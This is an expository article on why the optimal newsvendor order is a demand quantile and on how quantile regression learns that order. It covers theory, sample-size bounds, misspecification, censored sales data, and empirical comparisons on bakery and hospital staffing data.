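# Quantile regression as a basis for decision-focused forecasts in inventory and resource allocation

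## Why is the best order quantity a quantile of demand?

The newsvendor problem is a standard model in operations research of a decision made before demand is known. A seller decides how much of a product to stock, and it costs money if demand turns out to be higher or lower than that amount. The name refers to a newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning and cannot sell them the next day. The model fits many other commitments. In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) had in mind reserves of manpower and stand-by equipment as well as goods on a shelf, and hospitals as well as firms.

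The newsvendor's best order quantity is a quantile of demand, meaning a value that demand stays below with a given probability. The costs of the problem determine that probability. Firms usually forecast average demand for such a choice, but the average is generally the wrong quantity to order. Quantile regression estimates quantiles from past data, so it can provide forecasts designed around the decision.

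### The value of one more unit

Write d for demand, q for the quantity ordered, b for the cost of each unit short and h for the cost of each unit left over. An order then costs

C(q, d) = b · max(d − q, 0) + h · max(q − d, 0),

and the seller wants the q with the lowest expected cost. The two unit costs need not appear in anyone's accounts under those names. A shop that buys an item at 4, sells it at 10 and throws away what remains loses a margin of 6 on every missed sale and the purchase price of 4 on every leftover, so b = 6 and h = 4.

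Suppose the seller has already decided on q units and considers one more. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. With probability 1 − F(q) a customer wants the extra unit, and having it saves b. With probability F(q) nobody wants it, and having it costs h. The extra unit is worth buying as long as b(1 − F(q)) is larger than hF(q). Since F rises with q, the expected saving shrinks and the expected waste grows with each further unit, and the two meet where

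F(q\*) = b/(b + h), that is, q\* = F⁻¹(b/(b + h)).

The level b/(b + h) is called the critical ratio. It depends only on the relative size of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change the best order. If demand comes in whole units and F jumps past the critical ratio, the best order is the smallest quantity at which F is at least that ratio.

Arrow and his co-authors reached this balance by setting the marginal cost of buying and carrying a unit equal to its marginal expected utility. They did not print the critical ratio, but it follows directly from their condition when the purchase price per unit is constant and the penalty for a shortage is proportional to its size. If k is the cost of buying and carrying one unit, and v is the value of delivering it plus the penalty for failing to, their condition becomes F(q\*) = 1 − k/v, which is the critical ratio with h = k and b = v − k. By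 their figures, when demand is normally distributed, a stock two standard deviations above the mean is optimal only if v is about 44 times k, and three standard deviations only if v is about 740 times k. They recommended translating between the penalty and the chance of running out as a check on judgement, because outside a purely commercial firm the penalty is hard to estimate, and the implied chance of running out is easier to recognise as sensible or absurd.

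Suppose demand is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, with b = 9 and h = 1. The critical ratio is then 0.9, so the best order is 90.

| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the mean) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 80 | 2 | 32 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Ordering the mean, 50, costs almost three times as much as ordering the 0.9 quantile, 90. As a forecast of demand, though, 90 has a much higher mean squared error than 50, about 2,433 against 833. The table also shows that the cost changes little near the optimum, where an order ten units off in either direction adds only 5.

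### Pinball loss and quantile regression

Statisticians arrived at the same asymmetry from the side of estimation. The pinball loss at level τ, for a forecast q and an outcome d, is τ(d − q) when the outcome is at or above the forecast and (1 − τ)(q − d) when it is below. Put τ = b/(b + h) and multiply by b + h. The two branches become b(d − q) and h(q − d), so

C(q, d) = (b + h) × (pinball loss at level b/(b + h)).

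*Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) uses this identity to turn an inventory problem into a regression problem. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum lies, so minimising average pinball loss at the critical ratio is equivalent to minimising average cost. In the example, forecasts of 90 and 50 have expected pinball losses of 4.5 and 12.5 at level 0.9, and multiplying these by b + h = 10 gives the costs of 45 and 125.

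Koenker's textbook *Quantile Regression* derives the quantile by differentiating the expected pinball loss, which is the marginal-unit argument in other notation. If an underestimate costs three times as much as an overestimate, the best estimate is the 75th percentile. The earliest reference Koenker knows for this estimation problem is a 1964 paper by Fox and Rubin, but Arrow and his co-authors had in effect solved it for inventory thirteen years earlier.

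A seller who has a list of past demands instead of a known distribution can apply the same minimisation, choosing the order that would have cost least on average over those past days. This method is called sample average approximation, and in the plain newsvendor problem it gives a sample quantile. Koenker describes finding a quantile this way as replacing sorting with optimising. Sorting gives only a quantile of the list, but the optimisation problem extends easily to a model with explanatory variables.

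Those variables, or features, matter because a seller rarely faces the same demand every day. Suppose demand is uniform on 0 to 100 on ordinary days and on 0 to 200 on market days, and half of all days are market days. A seller who ignores the calendar does best by ordering 160 units every day, at an average cost of 105. A seller who uses the calendar orders 90 on ordinary days and 180 on market days, and pays 67.5 on average. Each of those two orders is a conditional quantile, the value that demand stays below with probability τ given the features x. Among all functions of the features, the conditional quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss, because a function that may take any value at each x can solve the newsvendor problem separately for every x. People also rely on this standard result far from inventory control, for example in remote sensing, as in *Canopy Tree Height Estimation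 Using Quantile Regression* (2026).

The market-day example also shows that adding a fixed safety margin to a mean forecast does not always give the best order. Mean demand is 50 on ordinary days and 100 on market days. A margin of 40 units gives the right order on ordinary days, but on market days it gives 140 where 180 is best, which raises that day's expected cost from 90 to 130. As Yuan and Wang explain, a fixed margin is right if demand is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the noise has the same distribution whatever the features are. The conditional quantile then has the same slopes as the conditional mean and differs only in its intercept. Under this condition the features shift demand without changing its spread, but market days in the example change both.

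Quantile regression fits a model of the conditional quantile by minimising the pinball loss over past data. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, introduced it for linear models, as a generalisation of the minimisation that yields ordinary sample quantiles. Fitting by least absolute deviations is the case τ = 1/2. The pinball loss has a kink, which rules out the closed-form solution of least squares, but the problem has an equivalent linear program. Give each past day i two auxiliary variables, sᵢ for the units by which the model's order would have fallen short and rᵢ for the units that would have remained. Then choose the coefficients β together with all the sᵢ and rᵢ to

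minimise τ·Σsᵢ + (1 − τ)·Σrᵢ, subject to xᵢᵀβ + sᵢ − rᵢ = dᵢ and sᵢ, rᵢ ≥ 0.

In an optimal solution, sᵢ and rᵢ are never both above zero on the same day, because lowering both by the same amount would keep the equation true and reduce the total. Multiplying the objective by b + h gives b·Σsᵢ + h·Σrᵢ, the total cost the firm would have paid over the past if it had followed the model. An ordinary linear-programming solver finds the global minimum.

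### Which number should a forecast report?

A quantile at one level is a point forecast, meaning one number per uncertain quantity, while a distributional forecast gives a whole probability distribution. A seller with the full distribution can find the best order for any pair of costs, but a point forecast is suited only to the costs it was made for. If b falls from 9 to 3 in the uniform example, the best order drops to 75 and costs 37.5, while a seller who keeps ordering the old 0.9 quantile pays 42. But one number is much easier to estimate than a distribution, particularly when the uncertain quantity depends on many features.

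A point forecast also requires choosing which number to report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for "a forecast" has no definite meaning until the person asking either discloses the loss function or names the feature of the distribution they want. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew the true process always reported the correct mean, and a pessimist always reported 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The mean is optimal under squared error, but the median is optimal under absolute error, and a forecaster who knew this beforehand and reported the median achieved 0.86. Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, extends the account to cases where predicting too little and predicting too much incur different losses. The best forecast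 is then a quantile whose level depends on those losses, and for a newsvendor that level is the critical ratio.

Firms usually follow a procedure called predict-then-optimize. They fit a forecasting model for accuracy, typically by squared error, and then use its forecast to solve their decision problem. If the forecast is a single number treated as certain, the result is called a plug-in decision. End-to-end learning, also known as decision-focused learning, instead trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions its forecasts lead to. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a newsvendor whose shortage cost is twice the holding cost. Squared error penalizes a forecast ten units too high and one ten units too low equally, while decision cost penalizes the high forecast less.

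A newsvendor who treats a demand forecast as certain orders exactly that amount, expecting no shortage or surplus. Muñoz, Pineda and Morales (2020) conclude in *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* that predict-then-optimize with a mean forecast is therefore inconsistent for this problem, because more data brings the order closer to mean demand rather than to the optimal quantile. They also show that, for the newsvendor, training a linear forecast end to end is equivalent to learning a linear rule from features to orders, which is Ban and Rudin's approach, covered in the next section. This equivalence is particular to the newsvendor. In their example of placing stock across a network of locations, the two methods generally give different decisions.

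Cristian and colleagues stress that end-to-end training generally requires solving the decision problem again at each training step, which becomes slow as problems grow. The newsvendor problem avoids this because its plug-in decision is the forecast itself, so end-to-end training reduces to quantile regression. Liu (2026) notes in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the field, that training on decision cost helps most when the model class is wrong, for instance when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship. When the class contains the true model, ordinary prediction training can learn faster, because passing forecasts through a decision discards information about how far off they were.

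### When the mean is enough

For one large class of problems the mean is the right forecast. Suppose decision q under outcome u costs u·Φ(q), where Φ is any function of the decision. Expectation passes through a linear function, so

E[u·Φ(q)] = E[u]·Φ(q),

and the expected cost of every possible decision depends on the distribution of u only through its mean. Two distributions with the same mean lead to the same best decision, however different their spreads. The decision itself may enter in a curved way. Muñoz and colleagues give the case of an electricity producer choosing an output level when market conditions are uncertain. Profit is quadratic in output but linear in the unknown coefficients, so their two conditional means determine the best output.

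Even here a more accurate model of the mean need not give better decisions. Liu considers a traveller choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost varies with an observable feature. The choice depends only on the feature value at which the second route's expected cost crosses 1. The true value is near 1, but a least-squares line that fits the data well overall puts it near 4, while a line with a much worse fit puts it in the right place.

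The newsvendor cost is outside this class because its slope changes at d = q. An extra unit of demand raises the cost by b when demand is above q and lowers it by h when demand is below q. If we replace demand with its mean of 50 in the uniform example, an order of 50 costs 0 and an order of 90 costs 40, so the smaller order looks better. The true expected costs are 125 and 45. Using the mean ignores the days when demand exceeds 50, which are the days that make the extra stock worthwhile. The mean is the best order when F(mean) equals the critical ratio, as with a symmetric distribution and b = h, but costs rarely meet this condition.

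### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In the newsvendor problem, there is a point forecast that gives the optimal order when treated as the actual demand. This forecast is a quantile of demand at a level known in advance from the costs, and a model can learn it from data. Outside the basic problem, some of these three claims can hold without the others, yet people often cite the newsvendor result to support one when the question is about another.

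The weakest claim is that some point forecast leads to the optimal order. This is nearly automatic for the newsvendor. The plug-in order equals the forecast, so a forecast equal to the optimal order will work. Liu calls such a forecast decision-corrected and warns that one need not exist in general, for instance when the decision has more components than the uncertain quantity. Limits on shared capacity, discussed later, also call into question the claim about the quantile level.

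The best forecast is a quantile at a known level only when the costs have a certain shape. Arrow and colleagues also considered a fixed penalty A for running out, however large the shortfall. With k again the cost of buying and carrying a unit, the best stock is then where the density of demand, the slope of F, equals k/A. Suppose k = 1, A = 100 and demand is exponentially distributed. If mean demand is 10, the best stock is about 23, which is the 0.9 quantile. If mean demand is 20, the best stock is about 32, the 0.8 quantile. The level changes even though the costs are the same, so it can't be set without knowing the distribution. A suitable point forecast still exists in both cases, since a seller certain of a demand of 23 or 32 would stock exactly that. Gneiting showed in 2009 that, under mild regularity conditions, a quantile at a fixed level is the optimal forecast for every distribution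 only if the loss is piecewise linear, possibly after an increasing transformation of the units in which forecast and outcome are measured.

Learning the quantile can fail even when its level is known. With seven past days and a critical ratio of 0.9, the sample quantile is the largest of the seven demands, because 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, which rounds up to 7. One day of exceptionally high demand then sets the order. A linear model fitted to a nonlinear relationship converges to the linear rule with the lowest expected cost, which may be some distance from the conditional quantile. Computation can also be difficult. Ordinary linear quantile regression is a linear program and easy to solve, but Yuan and Wang prove that choosing the best model under a cap on the number of features, with a standard penalty on large coefficients, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance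 in reasonable time.

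## What has been proved about quantile regression when capacity is unlimited?

A seller who knows the right quantile level still has to estimate the quantile from limited data on past demand. Most of the theory on this step concerns one product and a seller who may order any quantity. Much later work builds on the version of the problem in *The Big Data Newsvendor* (Ban and Rudin, 2019). The paper uses data from n past days, each with a demand d and a list of features x, such as the day of the week, the weather or recent demand, to find a rule that turns the next day's features into an order.

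The optimal order is the conditional quantile of demand at the critical ratio τ = b/(b + h), so the decision does not require knowing the variance of demand, the shape of its tail or any other quantile. The proofs mainly concern whether this quantile can be estimated from finite data.

### Learning the order from past data

Ban and Rudin's basic method uses a linear rule,

q(x) = β₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

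and picks the coefficients that would have cost least on average over the n past days. Machine-learning researchers call this principle empirical risk minimisation. With the newsvendor cost it is exactly linear quantile regression at level τ, and the linear program from the previous section solves it, with p coefficients and 2n auxiliary variables. The rule has to be linear only in its coefficients. A seller can add squares and products of features, or indicators that switch on above a threshold, and so approximate a curved relationship at the price of more coefficients. If the rule gives a negative order, Yuan and Wang note, the seller can replace it with zero, which never raises the cost when demand can't be negative.

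With many features and few past days, the rule with the lowest cost on past data fits noise. The second method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, multiplied by a weight ρ. Penalising squared coefficients gives a quadratic program. Penalising absolute values keeps the problem a linear program and tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, while penalising the number of nonzero coefficients requires integer variables. The result is a penalised form of quantile regression. Doubling both b and h, which leaves the unpenalised rule unchanged, now has the same effect as halving ρ.

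The third method weights each past day by how similar its features are to those of the coming day, usually with a bell-shaped function called a Gaussian kernel. It fits no coefficients. The seller sorts past demands and orders the smallest one at which the accumulated weight reaches a share τ of the total. Suppose past demands were 40, 55, 60, 80 and 120, with weights 0.5, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and τ = 0.9. The total weight is 3, so the accumulated weight must reach 2.7. It does so at the fourth value, and the seller orders 80. With equal weights the order would be 120.

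Ban and Rudin describe the kernel method as a new kind of nonparametric quantile regression. It minimises a weighted pinball loss, but separately for each new day, and it produces no fitted model that a seller could write down. It is closer to sample average approximation on reweighted historical data. In the common two-step alternative, the seller uses regression to estimate mean demand, rather than a quantile, from the features, then calculates the order by assuming normally distributed errors. If the errors aren't normal, that order can stay wrong however much data the seller collects.

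Ban and Rudin also prove that more data does not remove the error caused by leaving features out. When demand has two populations, such as weekdays and weekends, the order based on demand alone converges to the quantile of the mixture, which lies strictly between the two correct orders. In the earlier market-day example, that order is 160 units, while the correct orders are 90 and 180.

### What the finite-sample bounds guarantee

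How far can the average past cost of the fitted linear rule lie from the expected cost of the best possible rule? Ban and Rudin answer under several assumptions. The past days are independent draws from one distribution, the features are bounded, and demand never exceeds some D̄. Demand is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the noise is independent of the features, with a density that stays above zero over the whole range. Write m for the larger of b and h, and l for the smaller. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

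m·D̄·[2(m/l)(p/n) + (4(m/l)p + 1)·√(log(2/δ)/(2n))] + m·K·√(log n)/n^(1/(2 + p/2)),

where K depends on p and on the noise density.

The part multiplied by D̄ measures overfitting, the difference between the rule's cost on the days used to fit it and its cost on new days. It is proportional to p/√n, so if the number of features doubles, four times as many days are needed to keep it the same size. It also grows with m/l, which is 9 at a critical ratio of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

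The last term bounds the error in the order itself. With ten coefficients its exponent is 1/7, so halving the term takes about 128 times as much data. Ban and Rudin take this rate from a theorem on estimating quantile functions of unknown shape. The rate is slower than necessary for the linear demand they assume, because under standard conditions the coefficients of a correctly specified linear quantile regression converge at the rate 1/√n for any fixed number of features.

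The bound shows how the overfitting part scales with the number of observations and coefficients, but it is too loose to tell a firm how much data to collect. If b = 9, h = 1 and D̄ = 100, no two costs can differ by more than 900, so the bound rules nothing out until its overfitting part falls below 900. With δ = 0.05, that takes about 2,560 observations for a rule with only a constant term and about 240,000 for a rule with ten coefficients.

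The proof also has a gap. It relies on uniform stability, the property that deleting any one day from any data set changes the cost of the fitted rule by at most a constant times 1/n. Suppose b = 3 and h = 2, so τ = 0.6, and demand was 0 on 602 of 1,003 past days and 100 on the other 401. The best order is 0, because 602/1,003 is just above 0.6. If we delete one zero day, the share drops to 601/1,002, just below 0.6, and the best order jumps to 100. The cost on a day with demand of 100 then changes by 300, but the bound in Ban and Rudin's proposition is 0.45.

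The error is in a step that assumes the average cost rises from its minimum with a slope of at least l. In the example l is 2, but the slope is 1/1,003. The paper's bound for the kernel method uses the same step. The version with a squared penalty avoids the problem because the penalty adds curvature to the objective, which limits how far the solution can move.

The broad conclusion still holds. *Deep Neural Newsvendor* (Han, Hu and Shen, 2023) uses a different argument to prove a 1/√n rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for the overfitting part, and its result includes piecewise linear rules as special cases.

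Increasing ρ in the penalised rule reduces overfitting but moves the order away from the quantile, and Ban and Rudin's bound has a separate term for this shift. The kernel method has a similar trade-off in its bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A wide bandwidth makes the order more stable but gives more weight to days unlike tomorrow. Ban and Rudin choose both ρ and the bandwidth by the cost of the resulting orders on a separate stretch of data.

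### How many observations does a quantile need?

Without features, the sample quantile is simple enough to allow much sharper results. These start from an exact formula, also in Ban and Rudin, for the extra expected cost of ordering q when the best order is q\*. The extra cost is (b + h) times the average of a quantity that equals |q − d| when demand d falls between q and q\*, and zero otherwise. In the uniform example with b = 9 and h = 1, ordering 80 when 90 is best costs 10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5 extra, which agrees with the table in the previous section.

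The extra cost is thus the size of the mistake multiplied by the probability that demand lands between the estimate and q\*. A sample quantile typically misses q\* by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If demand has a positive density near q\*, the probability of landing in that gap shrinks at the same rate, so the extra cost shrinks as 1/n.

If demand rarely takes values near q\*, the sample quantile can miss by much more. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, measure this with a number θ. They require that an order a close to q\* satisfies

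|a − q\*| ≤ (1/γ)·|F(a) − τ|^(1/(θ + 1)),

where γ is a positive constant. Sampling error in F of about n^(−1/2) then allows an error in the order of about n^(−1/(2θ + 2)), and their product gives the rate n^(−(θ + 2)/(2θ + 2)). It runs from 1/n at θ = 0 to 1/√n when θ is infinite, which places no restriction on the distribution beyond a bounded mean. The sample quantile achieves the rate without knowing θ. Chen and Ma also prove that no other method can improve on it, even one that knows θ.

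A rate leaves open how many observations a given seller needs. Levi, Perakis and Uichanco (2015), in *The Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem*, bound the relative regret, which is the extra expected cost divided by the lowest possible expected cost. The probability that it exceeds ε is at most

2·exp(−n·ε²·min(τ, 1 − τ)/(18 + 8ε)),

whatever the distribution. To keep the extra cost within 10% with 95% probability, this formula calls for about 14,000 observations at a critical ratio of 0.5, 69,000 at 0.9 and 694,000 at 0.99.

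The exact number of observations needed is far smaller. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) prove in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* that the worst possible demand distribution for the sample quantile always has only two values, zero and one fixed amount. Finding it therefore means searching over one probability instead of all distributions, which a computer can do immediately. They also derive the best possible rule, which orders a blend of two neighbouring values in the sorted record. The table gives the number of observations needed to keep expected relative regret within a target under the worst distribution, at a critical ratio of 0.9.

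| Target | Derived from the bound of Levi and colleagues | Sample quantile, exact | Best possible rule, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,088 | 21 | 14 |
| 20% | 7,780 | 23 | 19 |
| 15% | 13,530 | 42 | 25 |
| 10% | 29,762 | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | over 100,000 | 210 | 161 |

Besbes and Mouchtaki obtained the second column by adding up the bound of Levi and colleagues over all values of ε, but Chen and Ma point out that the bound's proof covers only ε up to 1. The exact columns do not depend on this bound.

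More data can make the sample quantile worse. Besbes and Mouchtaki's formula gives a worst-case relative regret of about 21% for 15 observations at τ = 0.9, and about 29% for 19. With 11 to 19 observations, the sample 0.9 quantile is the second-largest value, and within that range each further observation can raise it but not lower it. If large demands are rare, a larger sample is more likely to contain two of them, and the seller then stocks for an event that isn't worth stocking for. At 20 observations the sample quantile becomes the third-largest value, and the regret drops to 27%. The best possible rule smooths out these jumps.

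These are worst cases, and regret is usually lower with real demand. Levi and colleagues trace the accuracy of the sample quantile to the weighted mean spread, which is the density of demand at q\* multiplied by the gap between average demand above q\* and average demand below it. In large samples, expected relative regret is approximately 1/(2n × weighted mean spread). For uniform demand, the spread is 1/2 and the regret is about 1/n at every critical ratio. For exponentially distributed demand, which has a long upper tail, the regret is about 0.7/n at τ = 0.5, 2/n at 0.9 and 10.7/n at 0.99. High critical ratios therefore need more data mainly when demand has a long upper tail, as it does for many products.

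### Older data, similar products and neural networks

Besbes and Mouchtaki assume that every past observation comes from the distribution the seller now faces. But a retailer planning a new colour of glove has records only for other colours and earlier winters. In *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions*, Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2023) allow the distributions to differ by a bounded amount. In one case, the probability that demand stays below any given level differs by at most two percentage points between the past days and the coming one. They compare performance with that of a seller who has no data and knows only the range of demand.

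Five observations then halve the worst-case regret of that uninformed seller, where the best earlier bound required 24,461. Sixteen cut it to a quarter, which the earlier bound implied was impossible with any amount of data. A seller who weights all past days equally cannot cut it to a tenth. More observations of this slightly wrong kind increase the worst-case regret past a certain point, called the effective sample size. Besbes and colleagues show that a rule that ignores some of the data comes close to the best possible performance. The effective sample size is even smaller when demand drifts steadily over time.

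Features add a different difficulty because the seller must learn a function. Han and colleagues estimate the conditional quantile by training a neural network on the newsvendor cost, which is quantile regression with a flexible model. They split the extra cost into two parts. One comes from randomness in the data and grows with the size of the network. The other is the distance between the true quantile function and the nearest function the network can represent, and it falls as the network grows. Balancing the two gives a high-probability bound on the extra cost of order n^(−s/(2s + p)), where s measures the smoothness of the true quantile function.

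This rate slows quickly as the number of features grows. With s = 1 and ten features, the exponent is 1/12, and halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. If the quantile depends on the features only through one weighted sum, the exponent becomes s/(2s + 1), and halving the bound takes 8 times as much. Han and colleagues also derive a sharper rate for expected extra cost and prove that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. A firm can therefore get a much faster rate only if its demand has simpler structure. A similar bound holds for records in which days depend on one another or conditions change, with an added term for how much the process shifts.

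### When the model cannot represent the true quantile

The linear-demand assumption simplifies proofs but is often false, and fitting a misspecified model gives only the lowest-cost rule in its class. Suppose a shop codes quiet days as 0, ordinary days as 1 and market days as 2, all equally common, with b = 9 and h = 1. Demand is uniform between 0 and 100 on quiet and ordinary days, and between 0 and 200 on market days.

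| Day | Best order | Cheapest straight-line rule | Chance that demand stays below the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet (0) | 90 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary (1) | 90 | 127.5 | 1 |
| Market (2) | 180 | 170 | 0.85 |

Ordering by the straight line costs 72.1 a day on average, while the best orders cost 60. More data would not close this gap, but adding an indicator for market days would close it completely. Demand stays below the line on exactly 90% of days overall, as it must for any fitted quantile rule with a constant term, so a firm that checks only this percentage would not detect the problem.

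*A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (Cao, 2024) proposes a correction that works with any forecasting model. It adapts conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to build ranges that contain new outcomes with a chosen probability, without assuming a shape for the distribution. The standard guarantee holds only on average over all days, and the shop's rule already meets it while producing bad orders. The firm therefore adjusts each forecast locally, by fitting a quantile model on part of its data and correcting for the model's errors on held-out days with similar features.

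In the shop example, the 0.9 quantile of demand minus forecast on held-out ordinary days would be close to −37.5, and adding it to 127.5 gives 90. If the firm pooled all three kinds of day, that quantile would be zero and the forecast would not change. With many features it is harder to choose which days to pool, because a narrow pool contains few days and a wide one mixes days when the forecast is too high with days when it is too low. Cao proves that, given the features, the probability that demand stays below the corrected order is close to τ, and that the gap shrinks as the pooled days become more numerous and more alike. The proof allows the noise to depend on the features but requires independent draws from one distribution. The method also gives a confidence interval for the quantile itself, and in simulations it reduced newsvendor cost by up to 38.6%.

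Adding features to fix a model creates the opposite problem, too many features. Choosing the best linear rule with at most k features and a squared penalty is the NP-hard problem from the previous section, but Yuan and Wang solve medium-sized cases exactly by branch-and-bound. This search discards whole groups of feature choices when a relaxed version of the problem shows that they can't contain the best one. It is faster when the relaxed cost is closer to the true cost. In their small example with two features and k = 1, the best rule costs 0.875. Their relaxation also gives 0.875, while the standard one gives 0.75.

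For larger problems, Yuan and Wang solve the relaxation once to get a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, then include each feature with that probability. If the penalty is strong enough, the resulting rule comes within a chosen tolerance of the best objective value, but it may use more features than the limit allows. For a limit of k = 10, their guarantee, which holds with 95% probability, allows up to 22 features. They also offer a greedy method that adds one feature at a time, but nobody has yet proved a comparable guarantee for it. If demand is linear in the few features that matter, their statistical bounds depend on the number of those features rather than the number available.

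### When sales records hide demand

All these results assume that the seller observes demand. A shop that runs out of stock records only what it sold, so its demand data are censored. Suppose demand is uniform on 0 to 100, the right order is 90, and the shop has always stocked 80. Its records show sales of exactly 80 on one day in five, so the 0.9 quantile of sales is 80, and quantile regression on sales recommends 80 again. For a single product without features, the fitted order can never exceed the largest past stock, and by chance it will sometimes be lower. A shop that keeps refitting on its recent sales can therefore order less and less over time.

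The newsvendor cost offers a way around this because its slope depends only on whether stock ran out. After a day with leftovers, ordering one unit less would have saved h, so a seller can lower the order by a small step times h. After a day with unmet demand, ordering one unit more would have saved b, so the seller can raise the order by the same step times b. The order settles where the two adjustments balance on average, at b·(1 − F(q)) = h·F(q), which is the condition for the optimal quantile.

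In their review of earlier work, Besbes and Mouchtaki credit several groups with gradient methods of this kind, including Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009). Others use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a survival-analysis method that treats a sell-out as evidence that demand was at least as large as the stock. It can find the 0.9 quantile only if the shop sometimes stocked at least that much. Besbes and Mouchtaki add that the guarantees for learning from such records are asymptotic and leave constants unspecified, so this setting has no exact sample sizes like those in the table above.

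### When the costs change

When b or h changes, the firm needs a quantile at a new level. If the features shift demand without changing its spread, the firm only has to update the constant term of the old rule. Otherwise the slopes change too, and the firm must refit the model. It can still use the past data because demand observations do not depend on b or h.

A firm that expects its costs to vary can fit rules for many quantile levels in advance, but separate fits may contradict one another, a problem called quantile crossing. Suppose the fitted 0.8 quantile is 60 + 10x and the fitted 0.9 quantile is 70 + 8x. The lines meet at x = 5, and at x = 8 they give 140 and 134, although no distribution has a 0.9 quantile below its 0.8 quantile. A seller who relied on these fits at x = 8 would cut the order from 140 to 134 when b rose from 4 to 9 with h = 1.

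Straight quantile lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so crossing matters only at feature values the firm encounters. Crossing at those values indicates sampling noise or a model with the wrong shape. A common repair is to sort the fitted values at each x from lowest to highest. Ban and Rudin's kernel method avoids crossing if the bandwidth is the same at every level, because all the quantiles then come from the same weighted data. Crossing doesn't affect a seller whose costs don't change, because that seller uses only one level.

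## Do quantile forecasts lower costs on real data?

Better demand forecasts lower costs on real data, but fitting the quantile directly accounts for only a small part of the saving. Instead of using quantile regression, a firm can forecast mean demand and add the quantile of its forecast errors at the critical ratio. This two-step method often does as well as a one-step method that fits the order quantity directly by minimising newsvendor cost, and it can do better at high critical ratios.

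The clearest evidence comes from *A data-driven newsvendor problem* (2019), a study of bakery orders by Jakob Huber, Sebastian Müller, Moritz Fleischmann and Heiner Stuckenschmidt. They separate three possible sources of saving, which an experiment that changes all three at once can't do. A firm can improve its demand model by using more data, more features or a more flexible method. It can describe its forecast errors more realistically, for example by using its own past errors instead of assuming a normal distribution. Or it can fit the order in one step, which lets the safety margin vary with the features.

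### The three main experiments

The German chain in the bakery study orders every evening for the next morning, and most of its goods keep for one day. The data cover eleven kinds of bread and bun in five stores over 88 weeks, or 55 orders a day. When a product sold out, the researchers estimated the missing demand from the usual pattern of sales through the day. They trained on up to 63 weeks and tested on the other 25, at critical ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The methods ranged from a weekday median to neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They trained the machine-learning models both on single series (one product in one store) and on all 55 series pooled, with extra features such as weather, holidays and store location.

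Ban and Rudin used patient counts taken at two-hour intervals in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital between July 2008 and June 2009. They assumed that every five patients need one nurse and that agency nurses cost 2.5 times as much as regular nurses, and they set the critical ratio at 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. They trained each method on 16 weeks of data, used it to set staffing levels six hours ahead, and tested it over eight weeks.

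Oroojlooyjadid, Snyder and Takáč (2016), in *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem*, used 13,170 demand records from 24 departments of a retailer in 1997 and 1998, with department, weekday and month as features. They trained neural networks directly on newsvendor cost for 100 combinations of unit costs, mostly with the shortage cost b above the holding cost h, and compared the networks with six other methods.

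### How much a better demand model saves

*Data-driven Inventory Optimization* (Müller, 2020) reports the bakery results in full. Each figure below is the percentage by which a method's average cost exceeded that of the cheapest method at the same critical ratio. Exponential smoothing is a standard forecasting method that gives recent sales more weight.

| Method | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
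|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday median, normal errors | 31.8 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| Exponential smoothing, normal errors | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Pooled neural network, normal errors | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pooled neural network, past errors | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Pooled neural network, one step | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 11.2 |

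The first three rows make the same assumption about errors and differ only in the demand model. Exponential smoothing removes most of the weekday median's excess cost, and the pooled network removes nearly all of the rest. A neural network trained on single series, with normal errors, cost 7 to 11% more than the cheapest method, slightly worse than exponential smoothing. The pooled network's further gain therefore came from pooling the series and adding features.

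Ranking the methods by the root mean squared error of their point forecasts also gave nearly the same result as ranking them by cost, with a median correlation of 0.94. Squared error works well for a forecast to which the firm adds a safety margin, but it is the wrong measure when the firm orders exactly the forecast amount.

At a critical ratio of 0.7, the pooled network led to higher costs than exponential smoothing with 6 or 13 weeks of history, and lower costs with 25 weeks or more. The weekday median got worse with more history because its summer forecasts then used data from winter days.

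The hospital results show a similar pattern. Ban and Rudin report average staffing costs in normalised units.

| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Sample quantile for each day of the week | 1.523 |
| Two steps: least squares with normal errors | 1.279 |
| One step: linear quantile regression | 1.326 |
| One step with extra features and a penalty on absolute coefficients | 1.174 |
| Kernel method with extra features | 1.156 |

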